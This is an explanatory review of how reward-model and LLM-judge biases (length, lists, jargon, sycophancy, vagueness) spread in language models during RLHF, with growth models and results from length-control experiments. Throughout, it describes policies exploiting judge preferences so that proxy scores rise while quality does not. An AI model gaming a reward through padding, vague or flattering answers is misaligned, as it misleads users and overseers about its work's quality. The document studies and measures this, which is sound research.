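# How judge-favored features grow in language models during reinforcement learning

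## Background: judges, training runs and how features are measured

A large language model first learns to continue text, and then learns to answer people in the way its developers want. For much of this later training, nobody can write down the one right answer, so the developers sample answers from the model, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained is called the policy, and whatever scores its answers is called the judge. In the best-known form for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judge is a second model fitted to people's choices between answers.

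A judge's score only approximates what the developers want. Some properties of an answer, such as extra length, bullet points, bold text, or a confident or flattering tone, raise the score regardless of the answer's quality. These properties are judge-favored features, and they can become much more common in the policy's answers over a training run.

### Training against a judge

The classic judge is a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents OpenAI's InstructGPT as the standard early recipe. Its developers fitted a reward model on comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, then trained the policy against it on 31,000 prompts. Reward models are usually fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. If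 the scores are equal, that probability is 50%. If the first answer scores one point higher, it is about 73%.

Developers can also prompt a language model to grade the answers, with or without a rubric, a written list of criteria that it marks as met or unmet. This is cheaper than collecting human votes, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training signal inherits the grader's blind spots and preferences in wording.

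Each training step then runs the same way. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the judge scores them, and an update raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The next step starts from the updated policy. To keep the policy from wandering off, developers charge it for its distance from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the whole objective as

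$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the training set *D*, *y* an answer from the policy π, *r* the judge's score, and π<sub>ref</sub> the reference model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes an answer twice as probable as the reference model does, the penalty on that answer is β ln 2, or about 0.69β. Extra length or extra lists therefore help the policy only as long as they add more to the score than to the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the policy near the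 kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Many recent runs omit the KL penalty. Lambert notes that it has become less common as training has moved toward reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among those that left it out. Whether a run had a KL penalty, and how large it was, is one of the first things to check when reading any growth curve.

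Developers pursue this objective with several algorithms.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network alongside the policy to predict an answer's final score at each token (a word or piece of a word). Tokens that lead to a better result than predicted become more probable. PPO stops moving a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set ratio since the policy wrote the batch, which limits how much a single update can change the policy.

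GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does not use the prediction network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the resulting value as its credit. If every answer in a group contains bold text, having bold text doesn't raise any answer's credit, because answers are compared only within the group.

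DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the objective above has an exact solution, which lets one compute an implied reward from how far the policy has moved each answer's probability relative to the reference model. The DPO update makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less so, with the most weight on pairs where the worse answer still has the higher implied reward. If the better answers in the data tend to be longer, the policy can also learn to write longer answers.

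Iterative preference optimization repeats this in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates new answers, a judge ranks them, and the policy trains on the ranking. The updated policy then starts the next round. The judge's preferences therefore influence every round, and after the first, the judge ranks answers that earlier rounds have already shaped.

### Which features judges favor

Judges reward longer answers, but this is weak evidence that they favor length itself, since longer answers often contain more information. Isolating a feature requires two answers that differ in that feature and in as little else as possible. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues built such pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for five features: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific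 ones).

GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The test compared the two rewrites, so that both versions carried traces of the rewriting itself. For a question about the benefits of exercise, a plain sentence on heart health and mood might become a numbered list or a passage about hemodynamic homeostasis, depending on the feature. The test used 100 queries per feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges under test were four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork preference data, and three language models prompted to grade (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

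Two figures summarize each result. Skew is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer with the added feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the judge's pick differs from the human majority's. Averaged over the five features, miscalibration came to 39.4%. The features behaved quite differently, though:

- **Length.** The reward models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, people 33.7%.
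- **Jargon.** The reward models picked it in 47.5% of pairs, people in 20.9%. The models did not favor jargon outright; they failed to mark it down as people did, and they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.
- **Vagueness.** The reward models picked the vague version about 61% of the time, and here too miscalibration exceeded 50%.
- **Structure.** Skew was highest of all, at 89.5%, but people liked the structured versions about as much, and miscalibration was only 12.6%.
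- **Sycophancy.** The reward models picked the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. The prompted language models picked it in roughly 75–85% of cases, against about 50% for people.

So a policy that learns to write lists may be giving people what they want, at least at first, while one that learns to be vague probably isn't. The human figures are somewhat noisy. Annotators agreed with one another only 71.9% of the time on length, and the annotators for vagueness were three of the paper's authors.

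Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 human comparisons, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. A slight preference in the data seems to become stronger in the model. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice. Correlation alone doesn't establish where the preferences come from, but further training on pairs in which the answer with the feature was explicitly the worse one cut average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, with most of the gain coming from jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models picked the longer answer 15 points less often, but their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points,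 well within the margin of error.

Not all reward models favor long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics, where an answer can be padded without changing whether it is correct. It compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with the same correct answer padded to about 477. An older reward model built on DeBERTa did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did worse, in effect penalizing verbosity. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Other biases appeared in all five models. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases, on questions they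 could otherwise get right.

Other researchers have found similar weaknesses using different tests. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs wrong answers formatted with equations and step headings with correct answers in plain text. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses real votes in which a person rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times longer than the other and had at least as much formatting. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve biases and finds that strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remain highly susceptible to several of them. All of these tests examine a judge outside a training run, so they show which way it would push a policy, but not whether a given policy moves, how far, or when.

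### Following a feature through a run

To track how a feature changes during training, an investigator saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint answers the same set of prompts, and the investigator counts how often the feature appears in the answers. These counts, plotted against training steps, form a trajectory. The prompts stay the same because some call for long answers or lists, so a change in the mix of prompts would look like a change in the policy.

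The way a feature is counted affects how its growth appears. For length, Bharadwaj and colleagues count tokens, while *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters. Recording only whether an answer contains a list misses any further growth in lists once every answer has one. The number of bold phrases per answer will rise simply because answers get longer, so a count per hundred words is often the better measure. Jargon and vagueness have no simple count, so investigators use another language model to label them, which adds a second judge with its own biases.

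Onset is the training step at which the rise first passes a stated threshold. Studies set different thresholds, so their onsets cannot be compared directly. Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely a study can date the rise. With a checkpoint every hundred steps, a sudden jump looks the same as a steep climb over eighty steps.

The same answers also get two scores. The policy is trained to raise the proxy score. The gold score comes from a source the investigators trust more, such as human raters, a stronger model or a check against known answers, and is not used in training. Wang and colleagues describe the usual expectation that a high proxy score goes with real quality early on, but that surface features come to dominate the score under stronger optimization. The separation is the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score levels off or falls. It is measured directly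 in the medical and science runs discussed later. The gold score can also be wrong. If the gold judge and the training judge both overrate vague answers, as the reward models and prompted graders in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did, both scores will rise together and no separation will appear.

### Length-controlled win rates

A common gold score is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's answer to a fixed baseline model's. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, computes it over 805 instructions with a version of GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that length easily changes the win rate. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9% when they told it to be concise, and rose to 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible.

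Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices, in which the log-odds that model *m* beats baseline *b* on instruction *x* are

$$(\theta_m-\theta_b)\;+\;\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta \mathrm{len}}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta \mathrm{len})}\right)\;+\;(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term represents the general quality of the two models. The second is the difference in length, passed through the tanh function so that each additional amount of text counts for less. The third accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. With the same two prompts, the baseline's length-controlled win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking of models also came closer to that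 of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell the most places were open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with the suspicion that training had raised their win rates by making their answers longer.

The correction is partial. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on how long its instructions told it to make its responses. The effects of lists and bold text also remain in the score unless someone adds these features to the regression, which Dubois and colleagues say is possible. The assumption of equal length is also a simplification, since some questions need a longer answer than the baseline gave.

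### What a rising curve leaves open

If answers double in length over a training run, the extra text may improve them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing the influence of length from a reward model more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. A gold score gives evidence of whether the extra text helps, to the extent that one trusts the score.

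The judge may also favor length. Paired answers can test this directly on the judge used in the run, and judges differ too much to safely rely on a result from another one. Even then, the plotted feature may be growing because it is correlated with another feature the judge favors. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that favored features are correlated, and that correcting a judge for length is likely to shift the pressure onto sycophancy or expressed confidence. A study that measures only length would miss this shift and count the correction as a success.

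The training loss can also lengthen answers, even when the judge does not favor length. Common versions of PPO and GRPO average the loss over the tokens of each answer. Lambert notes that this step comes from implementation practice, not the formal derivation. If two answers to one prompt score equally badly, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token of the long answer is discouraged a tenth as strongly as each token of the short one. Among good answers, the same averaging favors short ones. Answers could therefore grow longer in a run where the policy often fails, and the length curve would look like one caused by the judge. Distinguishing the two causes requires a second run with the same judge and a different averaging rule.

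## How fast a rewarded feature should spread: a simple model

In a real run, a feature's growth depends on the judge's preference, the algorithm, the prompts and chance. A simplified model shows the effect of the preference alone and provides a baseline for the measured curves. The derivations below assume that only one feature affects the score, that the judge rewards it at a constant rate, and that training follows the exact average gradient rather than an estimate from sampled answers. The numbers are illustrative.

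### A feature that an answer either has or lacks

Suppose that a share *p* of the policy's answers contain a list, and that a list adds *d* points to the score. One parameter θ controls the share through p = 1/(1+e<sup>−θ</sup>). This is the two-choice case of the softmax, the function that language models use to turn internal scores into probabilities. The average score is then a constant plus *dp*. Plain policy gradient moves θ uphill on the average score at a learning rate *h*, which gives

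$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=h\,d\,p(1-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=h\,d\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When *p* is small, the growth rate is proportional to *p* squared. One factor of *p* comes from sampling, since the judge can only reward lists that the policy writes. The other comes from the softmax, where a given change in θ barely moves a share close to zero. Integrating the equation gives the time needed to go from one share to another:

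$$t=\frac{1}{h\,d}\left[\,2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{1-p}\right]_{p_0}^{p_1}$$

With *h·d* = 1, the times are as follows.

| Share of answers with the feature | Time units |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 |
| 1% to 2% | 51 |
| 2% to 10% | 43 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 |
| 90% to 99% | 95 |

A feature that starts at 1% needs about 95 units to reach 10%, then another 27 to reach 90%. If it starts at 0.1%, it needs about 1,000 units to reach 10%. The −1/*p* term dominates when the share is small, so the waiting time scales roughly as 1/*p*. An investigator who saved a checkpoint every 50 units, starting from 1%, would record shares of about 1%, 2%, 16% and 97%. That looks like a sudden jump, although the process is smooth and the judge and the training haven't changed.

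The waiting time also scales as 1/*d*. A feature with twice the bonus but a tenth of the starting share therefore takes about five times as long to take off, so paired tests on the judge can't predict when a feature will take off unless we also count how often the untrained policy shows it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found a nearly exact inverse relation of this kind in runs discussed later.

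### Slow starts in the published theory

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) derived the same p²(1−p)² term in *Ray Interference* for a softmax policy with two possible actions. They also found that if the policy trains on the right action directly, as in supervised fine-tuning, instead of waiting to sample it, one factor of *p* disappears and so does the plateau. Going from 1% to 10% would then take about 2.5 of the units used above, instead of 95.

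*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result from the spread of the scores. It proved that the average gradient for a prompt shrinks toward zero when the policy's answers all score about the same, even if that score is poor. In a simplified linear setting, reinforcement learning needs time of order at least 1/STD², where STD is the initial standard deviation of the scores, while supervised fine-tuning needs time of order at most ln(1/STD). For the yes-or-no feature, STD² equals *d*²*p*(1−*p*), so the reinforcement learning bound has the same 1/*p* dependence.

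Their experiments make it unlikely that poor sampling is the whole explanation. In small classification tasks, where Razin and colleagues could compute the gradient exactly, reinforcement learning still failed to raise the score in reasonable time on inputs with a small initial spread. The Adam optimizer didn't solve the problem, because it rescales the update for the whole batch, so those inputs still contribute relatively little. Most of this evidence comes from small models and without reward models fitted to human feedback. A later paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), extends the theory to cover the proxy and true scores together. If the reward model gives the initial policy's answers nearly equal scores, both the proxy and true scores rise slowly, and the same reward model can produce fast improvement in one policy and slow improvement in another.

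A short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can remove much of the delay. On one question-answering dataset, Razin and colleagues used 1% of the labeled inputs and 40% of the usual fine-tuning steps, and reinforcement learning then reached 96% of the reward it reached after full fine-tuning. The same should apply to features nobody intended to teach. If fine-tuning data happen to raise the share of answers with lists from 0.1% to 1%, the model above predicts that the wait to reach 10% falls from about 1,000 units to 95.

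The theory of softmax policy gradients gives more general but weak guarantees. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) considers a choice among any number of answers with fixed rewards. It proves that after *t* updates the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most 1/(*c*²*t*), where *c* is the lowest probability that the best answer has at any point in training. If *c* is 1%, the guarantee is about 10,000 times weaker than if *c* were close to 100%. Convergence can be far slower in tasks with long chains of dependent decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) proves this even for exact gradients and a policy that starts with equal probabilities for all actions. A survey, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023),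 explains intuitively that progress stalls when the best action has a probability close to zero.

The slow start depends on the update rule as well as the judge. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes a method that weights each answer's contribution by the product of how much better than average it scored and how improbable it was. In the limiting form of the method, which drops all below-average answers, the bound on the time to leave a bad starting region grows with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. The proof assumes that every situation has its own parameters. The paper gives a counterexample with shared parameters, which all language models have, but a small neural network on an image task still recovered faster with this method than with the ordinary gradient. A training method that amplifies rare successes in this way should make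 both wanted and unwanted features start spreading earlier.

### Length with a fixed reference model

Length has no share to track, only an average and a spread, and every answer has some of it. Growth can therefore begin at the first update. Where it ends depends on the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

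which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives an optimum of the same form for GRPO with pass-or-fail scores.

Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance *s*², and the judge adds *b* points per token. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(*bL*/β), where *L* is length, gives another bell curve of the same width, with its center moved by

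$$\Delta=\frac{b\,s^2}{\beta}$$

If a judge adds one point per thousand tokens and β is 0.05, then *b*/β = 0.02. With *s* = 60 tokens, the shift is 72 tokens. The average answer length grows from 200 tokens to 272 and stays there however long training continues, because longer answers would increase the penalty more than the score.

The shift depends on the square of the spread. If the policy's answers to a prompt varied twice as much in length, the same judge and penalty would add 288 tokens. Two policies trained against the same judge can therefore end up writing answers of quite different lengths.

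Unlike the yes-or-no feature, length moves toward its new average without a waiting period. If training adjusts only the average length, the increase after time *t* is Δ(1 − e<sup>−*hβt/s²*</sup>), so growth is fastest at the start and slows as the penalty builds up. Without a KL penalty, the same calculation gives an increase of *hbt*, a straight line that continues until something outside this simple model stops it.

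The penalty guarantees a stopping point only if very long answers are rare enough under the reference model. If lengths are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, and the judge's reward rises by a constant amount per token, the objective has no finite maximum for any β. This is because, at large enough lengths, the exponential weight grows faster than the probabilities shrink. In practice, a cap on length would end the growth.

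With a fixed reference model, training adds *d*/β to the log-odds of the yes-or-no feature. If *d*/β is 3, a feature that starts at 1% settles at 17%, and if it is 7, at 92%. A feature can therefore level off far below 100% while the judge still rewards it. Mroueh proves a related result for GRPO with pass-or-fail scores: the success rate approaches a fixed value higher than the reference model's success rate.

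### Length when each round replaces the reference model

In iterative preference optimization, developers often make the policy from the last round the new reference model. The penalty then restarts from zero, and the shift repeats. If each round reaches its optimum and the judge stays the same, the policy after *n* rounds is

$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(n\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

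Five rounds at a given β thus give the same result as one round at β/5. Each round may stay close to its reference model while the final model ends up far from the original.

With normally distributed lengths, each round adds another 72 tokens. The growth compounds if lengths are log-normal and the score is linear in the logarithm of length, so that every doubling earns the same bonus. Let the logarithm of length have variance *v*, and let the score rise by *k* per unit of it. Each round then raises the average logarithm by *kv*/β, which multiplies length by

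$$e^{\,k v/\beta}$$

With *v* = 0.16 and *k*/β = 2, the factor is about 1.38. The table starts from a typical length of 200 tokens.

| Rounds completed | Reference fixed, normal lengths | Reference replaced, normal lengths | Reference replaced, log-normal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | 272 | 275 |
| 2 | 272 | 344 | 379 |
| 3 | 272 | 416 | 522 |
| 5 | 272 | 560 | 991 |

After two rounds, it would be hard to tell growth by a constant amount from growth by a constant factor in noisy data. The difference is clear by the fifth round, which matters for the measured lengths discussed later. Growth compounds in the log-normal case because the spread of lengths increases in proportion to length, giving each round a wider range to select from. If training makes answers more uniform in length, growth will slow.

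The log-odds of a yes-or-no feature rise by the same amount each round. With *d*/β = 3, a share of 1% becomes 17% after one round, 80% after two and 99% after three, so here too a constant preference produces what looks like a jump.

### Rare features and finite samples

In the smooth equations, a feature present in 0.1% of answers starts growing immediately. But with batches of 256 answers, such a feature appears in only about one batch in four, and one or two chance successes can determine what happens next.

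Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small language models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In these puzzles, a familiar tool usually removes an obstacle, but sometimes the obstacle has changed and only another tool works. They edited the training games to control how often the model tried the other tool after the first had failed twice. They then trained the models with a version of GRPO that had no KL penalty and did not divide by the standard deviation.

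Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the nine tested rules, 53 learned it on all nine, and only 19 fell in between. The best predictor of take-off was the number of groups expected, before training, to contain at least one successful switch. The chance of take-off was one in ten with about 10 such groups, even with about 35, and nine in ten with about 80. For rare actions this number is proportional to the starting share, so needing a fixed number of such groups again implies a waiting time of about 1/*p*. Where the switch had made up 1 of 232 decisions in the games, no run learned it on the normal training budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times that budget.

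These results also contradict the smooth model's prediction that the share of a rewarded feature never falls. In the runs that were too short, the switch lost between a quarter and a half of its small initial probability because the familiar tool kept earning rewards. A flat or slightly falling curve early in training is therefore weak evidence that the judge doesn't reward a feature. The experiment rewarded success in a puzzle rather than a judge's taste, and its largest model had 85 million parameters, so the threshold of 35 groups probably won't carry over to other settings.

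### What the model leaves out

**Correlated features.** A bonus for length alone also changes the average number of bold phrases if the two are correlated. If they are jointly normal under the reference model, the change equals their covariance times *b*/β. Suppose the number of bold phrases has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with length. With the numbers used above, the policy adds an average of 1.2 bold phrases per answer.

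**Competing features.** Mei and colleagues give an example with three answers, which earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it converges quickly on the best answer. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the second-best answer takes over first, and the best one then has to displace an answer that scores almost as well. Mei and Osband report that the ordinary gradient needed over 7,000 iterations to escape from this second start. Similarly, a common habit that the judge mildly favors could delay a rarer one that it favors more. Prompts can also compete. Schaul and colleagues showed that when two kinds of prompt call for different actions and share parameters, progress on one can stall or reverse progress on the other, so the policy learns them one after the other.

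Clipping makes the steep part of the curve less steep. If PPO or GRPO limits the change in a token's probability to 20% per batch, a feature that depends on a single token, such as an opening bullet, needs roughly a dozen batches to go from 10% to 90%. Clipping has little effect on the long wait before the steep part, because changes are already small then.

**GRPO's normalization.** Mroueh shows that with pass-or-fail scores, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation gives a success the weight √((1−*p*)/*p*), which is about 10 when *p* is 1%. If the feature were the only source of differences in score, its growth rate would become

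$$\frac{dp}{dt}=h\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{3/2}$$

The size of the bonus cancels out, so a slight preference would spread as quickly as a strong one. With *h* = 1, going from 1% to 10% takes 14 units and from 10% to 90% takes 11, and the waiting time scales as 1/√*p*. Real answers also differ in quality, which adds to the standard deviation and weakens this effect. Small groups limit it further. Under Lyu and colleagues' formula for groups of eight, a single success gets a weight of about 2.5 however rare the feature is overall, and the waiting time for rare features scales as 1/*p* again. In the puzzle runs of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation and using a strong KL penalty each raised the number of successful groups needed by about half. The smooth formula is therefore a poor guide to whether a rare feature starts to spread at all.

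Most runs cut answers off at a maximum number of tokens. As the average length approaches this cap, lengths vary less and growth slows, even if the judge's preference is unchanged. A judge may also stop rewarding length beyond some point, or start to penalize it. Either the cap or the judge could therefore produce a plateau much like the one from a KL penalty. An investigator can separate these causes by counting how many answers hit the cap and having the judge score padded answers at the plateau length.

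## Length under PPO with a learned reward model

In the simple model, length starts to grow at the first update and levels off once the KL penalty offsets the judge's bonus. Length also grew in early RLHF work. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO against a reward model fitted to human comparisons. They tried to limit the effect of length by using only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, but the policies still learned to write longer summaries. On news articles, summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter models averaged 127 characters after supervised training and 175 after PPO.

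Some of that length was useful, since labelers also liked fuller summaries. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length with a regression similar to the one Dubois and colleagues later applied to AlpacaEval. With this correction, the share of PPO summaries that labelers preferred to the human-written ones fell by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length explained roughly a third of the gap between the PPO and supervised models.

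The reward model overrated length only when the better summary was the shorter one. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers and the reward model then compared the edited versions with the originals. When the edit made a summary longer, the reward model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time and people preferred it 88.6% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people (an appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%).

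The instructions to labelers also matter. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labelers judged how good each summary was for its length, and length had an insignificant effect on the quality ratings.

### How much of the reward gain is length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) focused on length in *A Long Way to Go*. They started from supervised models based on Llama-7B, fitted a reward model on each of three preference datasets (WebGPT, Stack and RLCD), and ran PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04. WebGPT has open-ended questions with human preferences, Stack has technical questions with upvotes as the preference, and RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote the better and worse answers under different prompts.

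To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after PPO within each bin. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\mathrm{NRG}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{after}}-\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{before}}\right)$$

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
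| Comparisons in the dataset | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bins | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, PPO's answers scored hardly better than earlier answers of the same length. The 2% figure is unreliable, because few answers from before and after PPO fell into the same length bins. With a KL coefficient of 0.12, which left more overlap, the share was 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. The high share on Stack may be partly an artifact, because answers there were already near the 256-token limit before PPO, so the policy had little room to gain reward by lengthening them.

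The method attributes any gain that comes with extra length to length itself. If a 200-token answer scores higher than a 100-token one because it covers a second cause of the problem, the method still counts that gain as a length effect. The results therefore put a limit on how much the policy improved at a given length, but they don't show that the added text was padding.

### Training on length alone

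Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model and scored answers only by how close they came to a target length *L*:

$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, compared the results with the supervised model's answers. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

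| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

By this test, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did about as well as a reward based only on length. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may favor length, so their judgments are a weak gold score.

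Annotator bias can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the length reward added only 18 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers added 41 tokens and won 48%. PPO must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. It discourages repetitive filler, which is improbable under the reference model, so the policy may have had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. The RLCD result without the penalty fits this explanation, since the answers were longer but the win rate was near 50%.

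### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO. They tripled the KL coefficient. They rescaled the rewards using a running mean and standard deviation. They replaced overlong answers in each batch with other answers, so that no update could encourage them. And they added a length term to the score:

$$r'=r+\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here *N* is roughly the supervised model's average length, and σ is a running standard deviation of the reward. An answer of length 2*N* loses one standard deviation of reward.

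They also changed the reward model's data in three ways. The first, balancing, discarded comparisons until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one for each size of length difference. The second added pairs in which an answer to the right question beat a good answer to a different question. The third kept about half of the comparisons, selected based on an earlier reward model's confidence on them.

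The next table gives average length, with the win rate against standard PPO in brackets. A dash means the study reports no result. For the changes to PPO, the dashes mark runs in which the reward failed to rise.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, no PPO | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Standard PPO | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| KL coefficient tripled | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
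| Rewards rescaled | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| Overlong answers replaced | 127 (48%) | – | – |
| Balanced comparisons | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
| Comparisons filtered | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

No method worked in every setting. All of the changes to PPO reduced the final reward, and length still rose above its starting point in every run that converged. On WebGPT, however, rescaling the rewards cut the growth from 130 tokens to 28 with almost no loss in win rate, so most of the extra length there improved the outputs very little, even as judged by the simulated annotators.

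The KL results also roughly test the simple model, in which length growth is inversely proportional to the KL coefficient. Tripling the coefficient should have cut growth to a third. On WebGPT, growth fell further than that, from 130 tokens to 20, but on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The simple model assumes that lengths are normally distributed and that training has reached its optimum, and these runs may not meet either condition.

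Balancing the data had the most striking effect. On Stack, it lowered the reward model's correlation with length from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy's answers then shrank from 203 tokens to 148 and beat standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance. On RLCD, balancing only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

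A lower correlation didn't guarantee shorter answers, either. Adding mismatched pairs reduced it to 0.43 on RLCD without lowering accuracy, but the policy's answers still ended up at 112 tokens, longer than under standard PPO. The correlation is measured on answers the policy writes before training, and PPO soon changes what the policy writes.

### When the reward model learns to favor length

The preference for length was much weaker in the data than in the reward models. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at an average of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

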